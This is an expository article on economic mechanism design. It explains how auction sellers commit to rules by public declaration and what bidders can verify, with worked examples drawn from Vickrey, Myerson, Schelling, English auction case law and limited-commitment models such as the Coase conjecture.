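# Committing to a Mechanism by Public Declaration, and What It Lets Players Verify

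## Mechanisms, incentive properties and the designer's power to commit

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who have private information and their own interests. A government that sells radio licences does not know what a licence is worth to each telephone company, and the companies have no particular reason to tell it. But the government can choose the procedure, which sets who may bid, in what form, who wins and who pays how much. Economists call such a procedure a mechanism and the party who chooses and runs it the designer. Auctions are the standard example, but voting rules, tax schedules and the procedures that match doctors to hospitals are mechanisms too.

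Most of the theory assumes that the designer will carry out the rules it has chosen. This assumption is important because whether a bidder gains from honesty depends on what the seller will do with an honest answer. The usual account is that a designer earns players' confidence by publicly declaring the full rules before anyone acts. Researchers disagree about how much such a declaration achieves, and about whether a designer who wants to be bound has to make one.

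In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) traces the field to Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 urged economists to look at institutions as ways of communicating information scattered among many people. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), much of the early work compared how much information and computation different mechanisms required, and set incentives aside. Leonid Hurwicz brought incentives into the theory in a 1972 paper. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the theory's foundations.

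### One painting, two bidders

Suppose a seller has one painting and two people want it. Ada would pay at most 80 dollars and Ben at most 60. Each knows only their own figure, and the seller knows neither. A player's private information is called their *type*, so Ada's type is 80. An *outcome* specifies who gets the painting and what each person pays. If Ada gets it for 50 dollars, her utility is 80 − 50 = 30. If she doesn't get it and pays nothing, her utility is zero.

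*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) defines a mechanism as the set of strategies open to each participant, together with an outcome function that assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. Participants' preferences are not part of the mechanism, so a seller can rewrite the bidding rules but cannot change how much Ada likes the painting.

In a *direct mechanism* the only thing a player does is report a type, truthfully or not. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, write out one such mechanism for two bidders, where t₁ and t₂ are the reports:

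- if t₁ > t₂, the outcome is (1, 0, t₂, 0);
- if t₂ > t₁, the outcome is (0, 1, 0, t₁);
- if the reports tie, a fair coin picks one of these two.

The first two entries record who gets the item and the last two record the payments. Reports of 80 and 60 give (1, 0, 60, 0), so Ada gets the painting and pays 60.

A mechanism is *individually rational* if no player does worse by taking part than by staying out. Canetti and colleagues use a stronger version of this condition, which requires that an honest player's utility be at least zero whatever the others' types are. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, uses a weaker one, which requires only that each bidder expect a utility of at least zero when deciding whether to enter.

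Honesty has its own pair of conditions. A mechanism M is *strategy-proof*, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if for every player i

uᵢ(tᵢ, M(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, M(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ))

for every true type tᵢ, every false report t′ᵢ and every combination t₋ᵢ of the other players' reports. On the left is what the player gets by telling the truth, and on the right what the same player gets by lying. If the mechanism involves chance, both sides are expected values. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* is weaker. The inequality need hold only on average over the others' types, given the player's beliefs about them and assuming that they report honestly. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

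If the rule is strategy-proof, Ada can satisfy herself that honesty is safe by studying the rule alone. Under the Bayesian condition, she also needs a view of how Ben's value is distributed and some confidence that he will be honest.

Reasonable-looking rules can fail both. Myerson's lecture gives an example with one seller, who values an object at either $0 or $80, and one buyer, who values it at either $20 or $100, all with equal probability. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between. A seller whose true value is $0 and who reports it honestly sells for $10 to the low-value buyer and $50 to the high-value buyer, for an average profit of $30. Claiming $80 loses the low-value buyer but raises the high-value buyer's price to $90, for an average profit of $45. So the seller lies, and the planned even split doesn't happen.

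### First-price, second-price and ascending auctions

In an *ascending auction*, bids are open and the price climbs until only one bidder is left. Ben drops out at about 60, so Ada gets the painting for about that price. In a *first-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would reproduce the result of the ascending auction. He arrived at the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The direct mechanism above is a second-price auction.

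Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, which means that Ada does at least as well by bidding her true value of 80 as by bidding anything else, whatever Ben does. The table shows her gain from bidding truthfully, too low and too high against four possible bids by Ben.

| Ben's bid | Ada bids 80 (truth) | Ada bids 70 | Ada bids 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
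| 75 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 70 instead of 80 changes the outcome only when Ben bids between 70 and 80, and Ada then loses a painting she could have bought at a profit. If she bids 90, the outcome changes only when Ben bids between 80 and 90, and she then wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her. Otherwise the lie changes nothing, because Ada's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. The same reasoning works for any value and any false bid, assuming, as Vickrey noted, that the bidders are not colluding.

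The first-price auction gives no such assurance. If Ada bids 80 and wins, she pays 80 and gains nothing, so she has to bid less, and the question is how much less. Put the values on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose each bidder thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere on it. Suppose too that Ben bids half his value. If Ada bids b, she wins when Ben's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b as long as b is at most ½. (Bidding above ½ is pointless, because ½ already wins for certain.) With a value of v, her expected gain is

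(v − b) × 2b.

This is zero at b = 0 and b = v, and it peaks at b = v/2. Ben faces the same calculation, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value. Vickrey showed that with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, so ten bidders would each bid a tenth below their value.

If the original dollar values were drawn uniformly from between 0 and 100, Ada would bid 40 and Ben 30. But these bids are good only given what each bidder believes. If Ada learned that Ben was going to bid 30, she would bid 31.

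For these values, the seller gets 40 in the first-price auction and 60 in the second-price auction, but the two bring in the same amount when averaged over all possible values. The second-price auction yields the lower of the two values, which averages one third on the 0-to-1 scale. The first-price auction yields half of the higher value, which averages two thirds, so its revenue also averages one third. Vickrey found that only the spread of revenue differs, and that with two bidders the variance is four times as large in the second-price auction. Myerson later proved the general result that expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each case and on how well the lowest possible types do.

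A seller who wants more than this can add a *reserve price*, a minimum below which the item stays unsold. Myerson shows that if bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the best reserve is 50, however many bidders there are. With two bidders in a second-price auction, this reserve raises expected revenue from about 33 to about 42, because when only one bidder values the item above 50, that bidder pays 50 instead of a lower second bid. But one time in four, both values fall below 50 and the seller has to keep the item, even if a bidder would pay 40 for it.

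### The revelation principle, and where its proof binds the designer

According to the *revelation principle*, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and every player gets the same result as in the original. The designer can therefore consider only direct mechanisms that satisfy the incentive inequalities, and need not search through the endless other procedures with several rounds, entry fees or messages of any kind. In his lecture, Myerson credits several groups with finding the principle independently in the late 1970s and early 1980s, building on work by Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) matches it with a "fair play principle" that V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969, in a research tradition that Western economists did not cite.

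The proof is short, and the first-price auction illustrates it. The seller asks Ada and Ben for their values, computes their equilibrium bids, which are half of each report, and runs the first-price auction on those bids. Ada reports 80 and Ben 60, so the computed bids are 40 and 30, and Ada gets the painting for 40, as she would have in the original auction. In Myerson's phrase, a bidder who gained by lying to the seller could have gained in the original auction by "lying to himself". Ada could not do better by reporting 70, for example, because that would amount to a bid of 35 in the original auction, and if 35 had been the better bid for someone with her value, she would have made it there.

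The designer's commitment enters at the last of these steps. Once Ada has reported 80, the seller knows that she would rather pay 79 than go without, and the proof does not explain why the seller still charges 40. In Myerson's text, the seller implements the outcomes that the original auction prescribed, and the equivalence between the two mechanisms depends on this. If Ada expected to be charged 79, she would not report 80, and the direct mechanism would no longer reproduce the auction. The principle in this form assumes that the designer is bound by the mechanism, and it can fail otherwise. In the 2007 lecture, this assumption appears only in the word "trustworthy", which describes the central mediator to whom players report in confidence.

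### Choosing, announcing, being bound, being seen to comply

People who say a seller has "committed to a reserve of 50" may mean any of four things, and the arguments about public declaration are hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes these meanings.

The seller may simply have *chosen* the rule. Choosing tells Ada and Ben nothing, and the seller can think again at any time.

The seller may have *announced* the rule, say by printing the reserve in the catalogue. Bidders can then study the rule and judge for themselves whether honest bidding is safe under it. But if the bids are 40 and 30, both below the reserve, a seller who has no use for the painting would rather have 40 than nothing, and the catalogue does not prevent the sale.

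To be *bound*, the seller must be unable to make that sale, or demonstrably unwilling to. Something outside the text of the rule has to bring this about, such as an enforceable contract, a regulator, a reputation worth more than 40 dollars or a machine that the seller cannot reprogram. Hurwicz distinguishes the "legal" game, made up of the strategies that the rules permit, from the "true" game, which also includes whatever people are able to do in breach of the rules. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. On this view, people are wrong when they say, as they often do, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because they consider only legal moves and take for granted some means of making the specified outcomes happen. Hurwicz mostly has participants and officials in mind, but the distinction also applies to the seller, since selling below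 the announced reserve is an illegal strategy in the true game. Hurwicz's examples of enforcement range from parking-lot exits that slash the tyres of cars leaving the wrong way to judges whose own ethics rule out corruption.

Finally, players may or may not be able to see whether the seller followed the rules. Suppose Ada wins a second-price auction and is billed 60. If she never sees Ben's bid, she cannot tell whether 60 is the right price, even if the seller is scrupulous or bound by a contract that makes cheating ruinous. Conversely, a seller under no obligation might publish every bid and apply the rule exactly in this auction, but remain free to break it in the next.

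Announcing a mechanism can help bind the seller to it. Canetti and colleagues describe the traditional view, on which public declaration establishes commitment because any later departure "will be publicly known and hence punishable". This requires that somebody can observe the departure and that somebody is willing and able to punish it. If either condition fails, the seller remains free to depart from the announced mechanism. In principle, a seller can also be bound without an announcement. For example, a seller could lodge a sealed reserve price with a notary before the bidding starts, which would fix the price without any bidder having seen it.

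### The bound designer in the classic papers

Among the founding authors, Vickrey came closest to treating the designer's commitment as a practical problem. Vickrey conceded that the second-price auction "may not be automatically self-policing" to the same extent as the first-price auction, since the winner's price depends on someone else's bid. Vickrey proposed showing the winner the second-best bid and sending all bids first to a trustworthy holder, who would certify them and pass them to the seller together. With these safeguards, Vickrey expected "no real difficulty". Later textbook versions of the theorem about truthful bidding tend to leave out this third party.

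Hurwicz's 1972 paper introduced incentive compatibility as a property that concerns participants. *Incentive Compatibility* (Ledyard, 1989) summarises it as covering mechanisms whose participants would not benefit from breaking the rules, and this summary leaves out the person running the process. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out that the standard approach examines every bidder's incentive to cheat but assumes that the auctioneer has none worth modelling. Hurwicz returned to this gap in the 2007 lecture, where he said that a mechanism nobody can implement "remains a utopia" and that economists had paid far more attention to the information a mechanism needs than to its implementation.

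The assumption is visible in the constraints of Myerson's 1981 paper. Myerson places only three limits on a feasible auction: the seller has one object to allocate, cannot force anyone to take part, and cannot stop anyone from lying. None of these requires that the seller still want to follow the rules after reading the bids. The assumption is least realistic for the reserve price of 50, which raises revenue only if bidders believe that an unsold painting will stay unsold. Skreta (2013) calls that assumption "far-fetched". Christie's in Chicago auctions bottles of wine that failed to sell in earlier auctions, and the United States government puts timber and oil tracts up again when no bid clears the reserve.

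## The case for declaring the rules in public

The usual remedy for such doubts is to publish the rules before anyone bids and let people hold the seller to them. The strongest argument for doing this is that it solves several problems at once. Publication makes departures from the rules punishable, and it lets players work out whether honesty is safe before they reveal their private information. It also helps the designer predict how players will act, because those who recognise honesty as their best strategy will probably be honest. A printed catalogue is enough, without a trusted intermediary or special technology. The drawback is that published rules may reveal things the designer would rather keep private, such as costs.

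### The three messages

Canetti and colleagues, who go on to argue that a designer can have these benefits without publishing anything, write out the traditional procedure as an exchange of three messages. With one seller and one buyer, it goes as follows:

1. The seller sends the buyer a full description of the mechanism.
2. The buyer decides whether to take part and, if so, reports a type.
3. The seller announces the outcome.

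Public rules let the buyer make two checks. Before reporting, the buyer can verify that the rules are individually rational and incentive compatible, which is called *verification in advance*. The seller can help by attaching a proof, since a proof is usually much easier to follow than to find. After the outcome arrives, the buyer can apply the published rules to the report and compare the result with what actually happened, which is called *verification in retrospect*.

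Neither check can replace the other, because a seller can run a bad rule faithfully or publish a good rule and then ignore it. Checking the rule in advance means considering every type the buyer might have and every lie the buyer might tell, while checking a single run afterward usually takes one calculation.

Canetti and colleagues also compare the work involved. In the traditional procedure, the buyer's work before reporting grows in proportion to the length of the rules and the proof. The work afterwards grows in proportion to the time it takes to run the mechanism once, so checking the outcome takes the buyer about as much work as producing it takes the seller. If the announced outcome matches the published rule, there is no chance, however small, that the seller departed from it.

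With more players, each needs more information to verify afterwards that the rules were followed. Ada cannot check a second-price bill without seeing Ben's bid, so in the general version that Canetti and colleagues define, all players report their types publicly. Players also need to see any random choices. If a coin toss breaks a tie between Ada and Ben, the loser can check the result only if the toss was public.

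### Why a declaration binds

A printed rule binds the seller only if breaking it is expensive. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains the general logic with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe a bare refusal to go higher, because the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house.

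Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them. Walking away has become the buyer's best response to any price above $16,000, and a seller who understands the bet will accept that figure. The buyer has gained by giving up options. (The seller's best reply, as Schelling notes, is to find the outsider and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the device works only if the outsider is hard to reach or to persuade.)

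A declaration can sometimes replace the bet, with the buyer's reputation at stake instead of the $5,000. Schelling says that "a loud declaration by itself may provide the commitment", but only if paying more would cause the buyer an intolerable loss of prestige or bargaining reputation, the higher payment would certainly become known, and the seller understands all of this.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became the book's second chapter, adds that people can pledge a reputation in this way only if others know both the initial position and the final outcome. This is probably the best argument for publishing the rules of an auction, because bidders who see the outcome but never saw the rules have nothing to compare it with.

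One of Schelling's examples shows a public declaration failing because countries could not check whether it was carried out. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that countries with especially sound policies would get more aid and others less. But it had not settled the base figures from which it would add or subtract, and settling them would take judgement. No country could have told whether it had received a bonus or a penalty, and Schelling wrote that the plan "suffered from implausibility". A designer who wants a declaration to bind has to state it in terms that outsiders can check.

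It also matters who would object to a breach. Schelling separates promises, which are made to the other party, from commitments against the other party, which somebody else has to enforce. An auctioneer's rules usually contain both. "The winner pays the second-highest bid" is a promise to the winner, who has good reason to complain if charged more. "Nothing sells for less than 50" is a commitment against the bidders. If the seller breaks it and sells Ada the painting for 40, Ada won't object, so the penalty has to come from others, chiefly future bidders who conclude that this seller will accept less than the reserve. Publication therefore gives more support to rules that protect bidders than to rules that protect the seller's revenue.

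### Courts and reputations

Schelling remarks that a company's "right" to be sued is the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to a company that no creditor could take to court. English law gives auctioneers this power. *Heathcote Ball & Co (Commercial Auctions) Ltd v Barry* (2000), a Court of Appeal case, concerned two new engine analysers that the manufacturer sold for £14,521 each. Customs and Excise had instructed an auctioneer in Northampton to sell them without reserve, and the auctioneer had told Paul Barry, who ran a car-tuning business, that he would do so. At the auction in June 1997, the auctioneer asked for £5,000, then £3,000, and got no bids. Barry then bid £200 for each machine. The auctioneer refused, withdrew the machines, and sold them a few days later through a magazine advertisement for £750 each.

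Barry sued and won £27,600, and the auctioneer's appeal failed. The judges held that announcing a sale without reserve amounts to an offer to sell to the highest bidder, which the bidder accepts by bidding. They followed the majority in an 1859 case, *Warlow v Harrison*, who had compared such an auctioneer to a railway company that publishes a timetable and can then be sued by a ticket holder. The auctioneer argued that bidders give nothing in return for the promise. The court replied that bidders take the risk that their bids will be accepted and help drive the price up, and that more people are likely to attend a sale that they know has no reserve. This last point is an economic argument for declaring the rule, since an auctioneer draws a bigger crowd when people believe the announcement.

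But the law does not enforce everything an auctioneer says in public. The judgment also discusses *Harris v Nickerson* (1873), in which a man attended an auction and found that the office furniture he had seen advertised was no longer for sale. He claimed his expenses and lost, because the advertisement did not oblige the auctioneer to hold the sale. An auctioneer who puts up a lot without reserve and receives a bid, however, has to follow the rule.

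The size of the penalty also matters. Barry's award was large because the only evidence of replacement cost was the manufacturer's price, and one judge called him "perhaps fortunate" in this. If the court had valued the machines at the £1,500 they eventually sold for, the award would have been £1,100 after deducting Barry's bids of £400, which is exactly the extra money that breaking the rule brought in. Damages on that scale would only cancel the gain, so if even a few breaches went unnoticed, breaking the rule would be profitable on average.

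Courts cannot be the whole explanation. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that relying on the state to enforce contracts raises the question of what makes state officials do their duty. Hurwicz mentions that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner agree with Hobbes that enforcement is important but reject the idea that it requires a sovereign.

Myerson uses a two-round example to show how two parties can enforce good behaviour on each other. In each round, both players choose whether to be friendly or aggressive. In round one, mutual friendliness gives each player 30, but a player who is aggressive against a friendly partner gets 50. In round two, mutual friendliness gives each player 50 and mutual aggression gives each 20, and neither player can gain by departing alone from either pattern. Suppose both expect a friendly second round if the first was friendly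 and an aggressive one if it was not. Cheating in round one then gains a player 20 immediately but loses 30 later, which leaves anyone who values a later dollar at more than two thirds of a present one worse off.

A seller who deals repeatedly with the same bidders, or whose conduct future bidders will hear about, is in a similar position. But the example works only because both players learn what happened in round one before they choose again, and because round two can go well or badly. If round two repeated the payoffs of round one, aggression would be the best choice there regardless of what happened earlier, and the threat would not be credible. A seller who auctions one painting and then leaves the trade has little to lose from a spoiled reputation, so bidders would be wise to want an enforceable contract.

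### How clearly others must see the commitment

Theorists have disputed how much a little uncertainty about a commitment weakens it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight error. Suppose everyone expects the leader to make a particular commitment, and the follower sees a signal of it that is occasionally wrong. When the signal shows something unexpected, the follower attributes it to error and responds as planned. The leader's actual choice then has no influence on the follower, so the leader might as well do whatever is best against that fixed response. If this result always held, a seller whose bidders had learned the rules from slightly unreliable hearsay would get none of the benefits of moving first.

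Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on assuming that players never randomise their choices. Without that assumption, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which comes close to the perfect-observation result when the error is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, with signals of differing quality, which found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. So a declaration probably has to be clear, but small misunderstandings should not destroy its value.

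### A lottery with two prices

For a posted price or a second-price auction, verification in advance hardly seems necessary, because every rule of that form is incentive compatible whatever the price or the reserve. Canetti and colleagues give a simple example in which the check has real work to do. A seller offers one item to one buyer in two halves: a price s₁ for a half-chance of getting the item, and a price s₂ for the other half-chance. The buyer reports a value v, and the rule is:

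- if v/2 is less than s₁, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing;
- otherwise, if v/2 is less than s₂, the buyer pays s₁ and gets the item with probability one half;
- otherwise, the buyer pays s₁ + s₂ and gets the item for certain.

The seller draws the lottery in public. The buyer cares only about expected gain, so a half-chance of something worth 70 is worth 35.

Take s₁ = 20 and s₂ = 40. The table shows what three buyers would gain from each possible report, in whole dollars.

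| True value | Reports under 40 (nothing) | Reports 40 to 79 (half-chance for 20) | Reports 80 or more (item for 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | −5 | −30 |
| 70 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

In every row, the honest report leads to the largest gain. With the prices swapped, so that s₁ = 40 and s₂ = 20, a report under 80 gets nothing, and a report of 80 or more gets the item for 60. The half-chance disappears because no number can be at least 40 and also less than 20. A buyer who values the item at 70 gets nothing by reporting honestly, but gains 10 by claiming 80 and getting the item for 60.

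In general, the mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. To prove this, let t be the buyer's true value. Getting nothing is worth 0, the half-chance is worth t/2 − s₁, and the certain item is worth t − s₁ − s₂. Moving from nothing to the half-chance therefore adds t/2 − s₁, and moving from the half-chance to the certain item adds t/2 − s₂.

Suppose first that s₁ ≤ s₂. If t/2 is below s₁, it is also below s₂, so both moves make the buyer worse off and getting nothing is best. If t/2 is at least s₁ but below s₂, only the second move makes the buyer worse off, so the half-chance is best. If t/2 is at least s₂, neither move makes the buyer worse off, so the certain item is at least as good as the other options. The rule gives an honest buyer the best outcome in each case, so the buyer cannot gain by lying.

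Suppose instead that s₁ > s₂. Then s₁ + s₂ < 2s₁. A buyer whose value t lies between these two amounts has t/2 < s₁, and so gets nothing by reporting honestly. If this buyer reports 2s₁, half of the report equals s₁, which is enough to pass both tests. The buyer then gets the item for s₁ + s₂, which is less than t, and so gains by misreporting. With prices of 40 and 20, this applies to values between 60 and 80.

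An honest buyer's expected gain is never negative under either pair of prices, so both mechanisms are individually rational, but only one is incentive compatible. The total price of the item is also 60 under both. A buyer told only that the item costs 60 and that honest buyers never expect to lose would not know whether to be honest, because that depends on which of the two prices is higher.

The seller has a stake in this too. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With prices of 20 and 40, the seller can count on honest reports and expect revenue of 20, from a 40 per cent chance of receiving 20 and a 20 per cent chance of receiving 60. With the prices reversed, a seller who assumed honesty would forecast revenue of 12, from buyers with values of at least 80. But every buyer with a value above 60 gains by reporting at least 80, and if they all do, expected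 revenue is 24. The reversed prices may well bring in more money, but the seller can no longer infer the buyer's value from the report, and revenue depends on how many buyers notice that they can gain by overstating their value.

### Why the check comes before the reports

Suppose the seller does not publish the prices, and a buyer with a value of 70 knows that they are 20 and 40 but not which is which. The buyer thinks there is a probability q that they are in the bad order. An honest report gains the buyer 15 if the order is good and nothing if it is bad, for an expected gain of 15(1 − q). Reporting 80 gains 10 either way, so lying is better whenever q is above one third. Even an honest seller with well-ordered prices would then receive false reports from moderately suspicious buyers, and would have to guess how suspicious they were.

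Publishing the prices after the report would not fix this. If the order was bad and the buyer had honestly reported 70, the buyer could confirm only that the seller had followed the rule, which gives nothing to a report of 70. Reporting honestly under that rule would still have been a mistake.

Late publication also lets the seller choose prices to suit the report. After reading a report of 70, the seller could announce that both prices are 35. Half of 70 is 35, which passes both tests, so an honest buyer pays 70, the item's full value to them, and gains nothing. The published document still passes every check, because s₁ ≤ s₂ satisfies the condition for incentive compatibility and the outcome matches the announced rule. The proof assumes that the prices stay the same whatever the buyer reports, and publishing them beforehand lets the buyer rely on that.

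### Understanding the rules and noticing a breach

The argument for open declaration assumes that players can understand the declared mechanism. The two-price lottery takes three lines to state, and its proof takes a couple of paragraphs. But Canetti and colleagues would also count a Python function as a description of a mechanism, and that could run to thousands of lines. A buyer who can follow neither the rules nor the proof must go back to estimating q or trust someone else's reading, so for that buyer a published mechanism is not much better than an unpublished one.

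The argument also assumes that players can see enough to notice a breach. In *Barry*, the auctioneer told the whole room that he would not sell for £200. In *Warlow*, the plaintiff had bid sixty guineas for a horse when another person bid sixty-one. He had grounds to sue only because someone told him that the other bidder was the horse's owner. Otherwise, he would have taken the owner for an ordinary rival bidder.

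## The case that a promise does not bind a designer who can act again

A seller can follow a published rule exactly and still undo its effect later. Suppose a painting has a published reserve of 50, nobody bids that much, and the seller withdraws it as promised. A week later, the seller lists it again with a reserve of 25. Unless the first catalogue ruled out a second sale, no court would find a breach, and bidders would have no violation to report.

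Economists say a designer has *limited commitment* when it is bound for part of the interaction and can choose freely afterwards. Most work on limited commitment assumes that a seller does not cheat during a sale. After the sale, the seller can offer the same item again on different terms, or exploit what players revealed under the old rules. Players who look ahead will expect both, so a mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy in a single sale may reward lying when another sale can follow.

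### One buyer, two days

A seller has one item that cost nothing to make, and there is one buyer. The seller thinks the buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller names a price today and, if the item is still unsold, another tomorrow. Both value a dollar tomorrow at 80 cents today, so their *discount factor* is 0.8.

If a price p binds the seller on both days, the buyer gains nothing by waiting, so any sale happens today. The buyer buys with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

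Now suppose the seller merely declares that 0.5 is final, and the buyer believes it. If the item doesn't sell, the seller infers that the buyer's value is below 0.5 and tomorrow cuts the price to 0.25, the best price for a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.55 who expects this gains 0.05 by buying today and 0.8 × (0.55 − 0.25) = 0.24 by waiting. Even a buyer with a value of 1 would wait, since buying today gains 0.5 and waiting gains 0.6. Buyers therefore have no reason to believe the declaration, which benefits the seller only if they do.

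To find what happens when nobody is fooled, work backwards. Suppose buyers with values above some cut-off k buy today. Tomorrow the seller faces values between 0 and k and charges k/2. A buyer with a value of exactly k must be indifferent between the two days, so today's price p satisfies

k − p = 0.8 × (k − k/2), which gives p = 0.6k.

The seller sells today with probability 1 − k and tomorrow with probability k/2. Expected profit is

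0.6k(1 − k) + 0.8 × (k/2) × (k/2) = 0.6k − 0.4k².

Profit peaks at 0.225 when k = 0.75, with a price of 0.45 today and 0.375 tomorrow. Charging 0.5 today would reduce profit slightly, to 0.222, because only buyers with values above 0.83 would pay it.

The seller has lost a tenth of the profit that a binding promise would have earned, without deceiving anyone. The buyer's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.1625. The seller therefore has the strongest reason to want a binding promise, and would pay up to 0.025 for a way to make one.

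### The Coase conjecture

The loss can be much larger when the seller can keep cutting the price. In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that the only seller of a durable good has to compete with its own future offers. The *Coase conjecture*, as stated in *The effect of a finite time horizon in the durable good monopoly* (2014), is that a monopolist without commitment power cannot sell above the competitive price as the time between price changes approaches zero. Buyers expect the seller to cut the price later to reach customers who value the good less, so they wait, and the seller has to start with a low price.

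With values uniform on 0 to 1 and no last day, the problem has an exact solution if buyers respond only to the current price. A buyer accepts any price up to s times their value, where s = √(1 − δ) and δ is the discount factor. The seller opens at s/(1 + s), and profit is half the opening price. With δ = 0.99, s is 0.1 and the seller opens at about 0.091. The buyer who is just willing to accept has a value of 0.909 and gains 0.818. If that buyer waited a day, the price would be 0.083 and the gain 0.826, which is also worth 0.818 after discounting.

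The table compares the seller's profit in this case with the two-day case. A binding price would earn 0.25 throughout.

| Discount factor | Profit with two days | Profit with no last day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.207 |
| 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.155 |
| 0.99 | 0.248 | 0.045 |

Patience helps a seller who has a deadline but badly hurts one who doesn't. If there are two days and buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, nearly all of them wait for the second day, when the price is final because there is no third. A deadline is therefore a form of commitment, but a weak one if it is distant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes a profit of 0.058 and an opening price of 0.115 for 200 periods with a discount factor of 0.99.

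Theorists in the 1980s confirmed the conjecture for every *stationary* equilibrium, meaning one in which buyers respond only to the current price (Liu, Mierendorff and Shi, 2023, *Coasian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions*). But the conjecture can fail when buyers also respond to the seller's past prices. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that if some buyers' values come arbitrarily close to the seller's cost, a patient seller can earn nearly as much as it would if its promise were binding. The seller lowers the price very slowly, because everyone expects a single faster cut to make prices collapse.

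Reputation can't replace a binding price if every possible buyer values the item at clearly more than it costs the seller. The seller eventually does best to sell to everyone left at the lowest possible value, so the game has an end, and the threat fails by backward induction from that point. Reputation can work in some other markets, but only if buyers happen to hold the expectations that support it.

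### Why the revelation principle fails

A seller who can act again also undermines the revelation principle, which lets a designer with full commitment consider only mechanisms in which players report honestly. In a direct version of the two-day equilibrium, the buyer reports a value and gets the item today for 0.45 if the report is at least 0.75. Otherwise, the seller offers it tomorrow for 0.375. But if a buyer honestly reports 0.6, the seller can charge 0.6 tomorrow instead, so the buyer would rather report a lower value. The direct mechanism fails because an honest report reveals the buyer's exact value, while in the original equilibrium the seller learned only that it was below 0.75.

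Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that a weaker version of the revelation principle holds with one agent. The designer can still use a direct mechanism, and honesty can still be one of the agent's best strategies, but the agent may not always be honest.

An example shows why the designer may want it that way. Suppose the buyer's value is 2 with probability three quarters and 1 with probability one quarter, with the same two days and discount factor of 0.8. A binding price of 2 would earn 1.5.

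If the high-value buyer always reports "high", a report of "low" proves that the value is 1, and the seller will charge 1 tomorrow. The high-value buyer could gain 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8 by reporting "low", so today's price can be at most 1.2. Total expected revenue is 1.1, with 0.75 × 1.2 from today and 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 from tomorrow.

Suppose instead that the high-value buyer reports truthfully only two thirds of the time, so half of the "low" reports are false. After a "low" report, a price of 2 tomorrow sells half the time and a price of 1 always sells, so the seller expects 1 from either and may as well charge 2. The high-value buyer then gains nothing by pretending to be low, and the seller can charge 2 today as well. Revenue is 0.5 × 2 from today plus 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 from tomorrow, or 1.4, which is higher than before because the reports are less informative.

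This repair does not extend to auctions in general. Bester and Strausz also found that it fails with several agents. Evans and Reiche report in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that payments agreed in advance can make it work if only one agent has private information, but not if more than one does.

### Rules that fix what the designer learns

A sale is awkward to run if it asks the buyer to lie exactly one third of the time. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) moves the randomness from the buyer into the mechanism. In its model, the buyer sends a report that the seller never sees. The mechanism then produces an outcome and a public message, and the seller learns only these.

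In the two-value example, the buyer now always reports truthfully because the seller cannot read the report. When the report is "high", the mechanism sells the item for 2 with probability two thirds and announces that the buyer's value is high. With probability one third, it sells nothing and announces that the chance of a high value is one half. A report of "low" always leads to this second announcement, which is correct because half of the buyers who trigger it have high values. Revenue is again 1.4.

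Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this form, which they call *canonical*, are enough to reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the larger game in which the designer may offer any mechanism each period. In a canonical mechanism, the agent reports a type and the public message is a belief about that type. The allocation depends on the report only through the belief. The designer's problem then has these constraints:

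- the agent must be willing to take part;
- the agent must be willing to report honestly;
- the beliefs must be the ones that Bayes' rule implies, so the mechanism cannot announce a one-half chance that is really one third;
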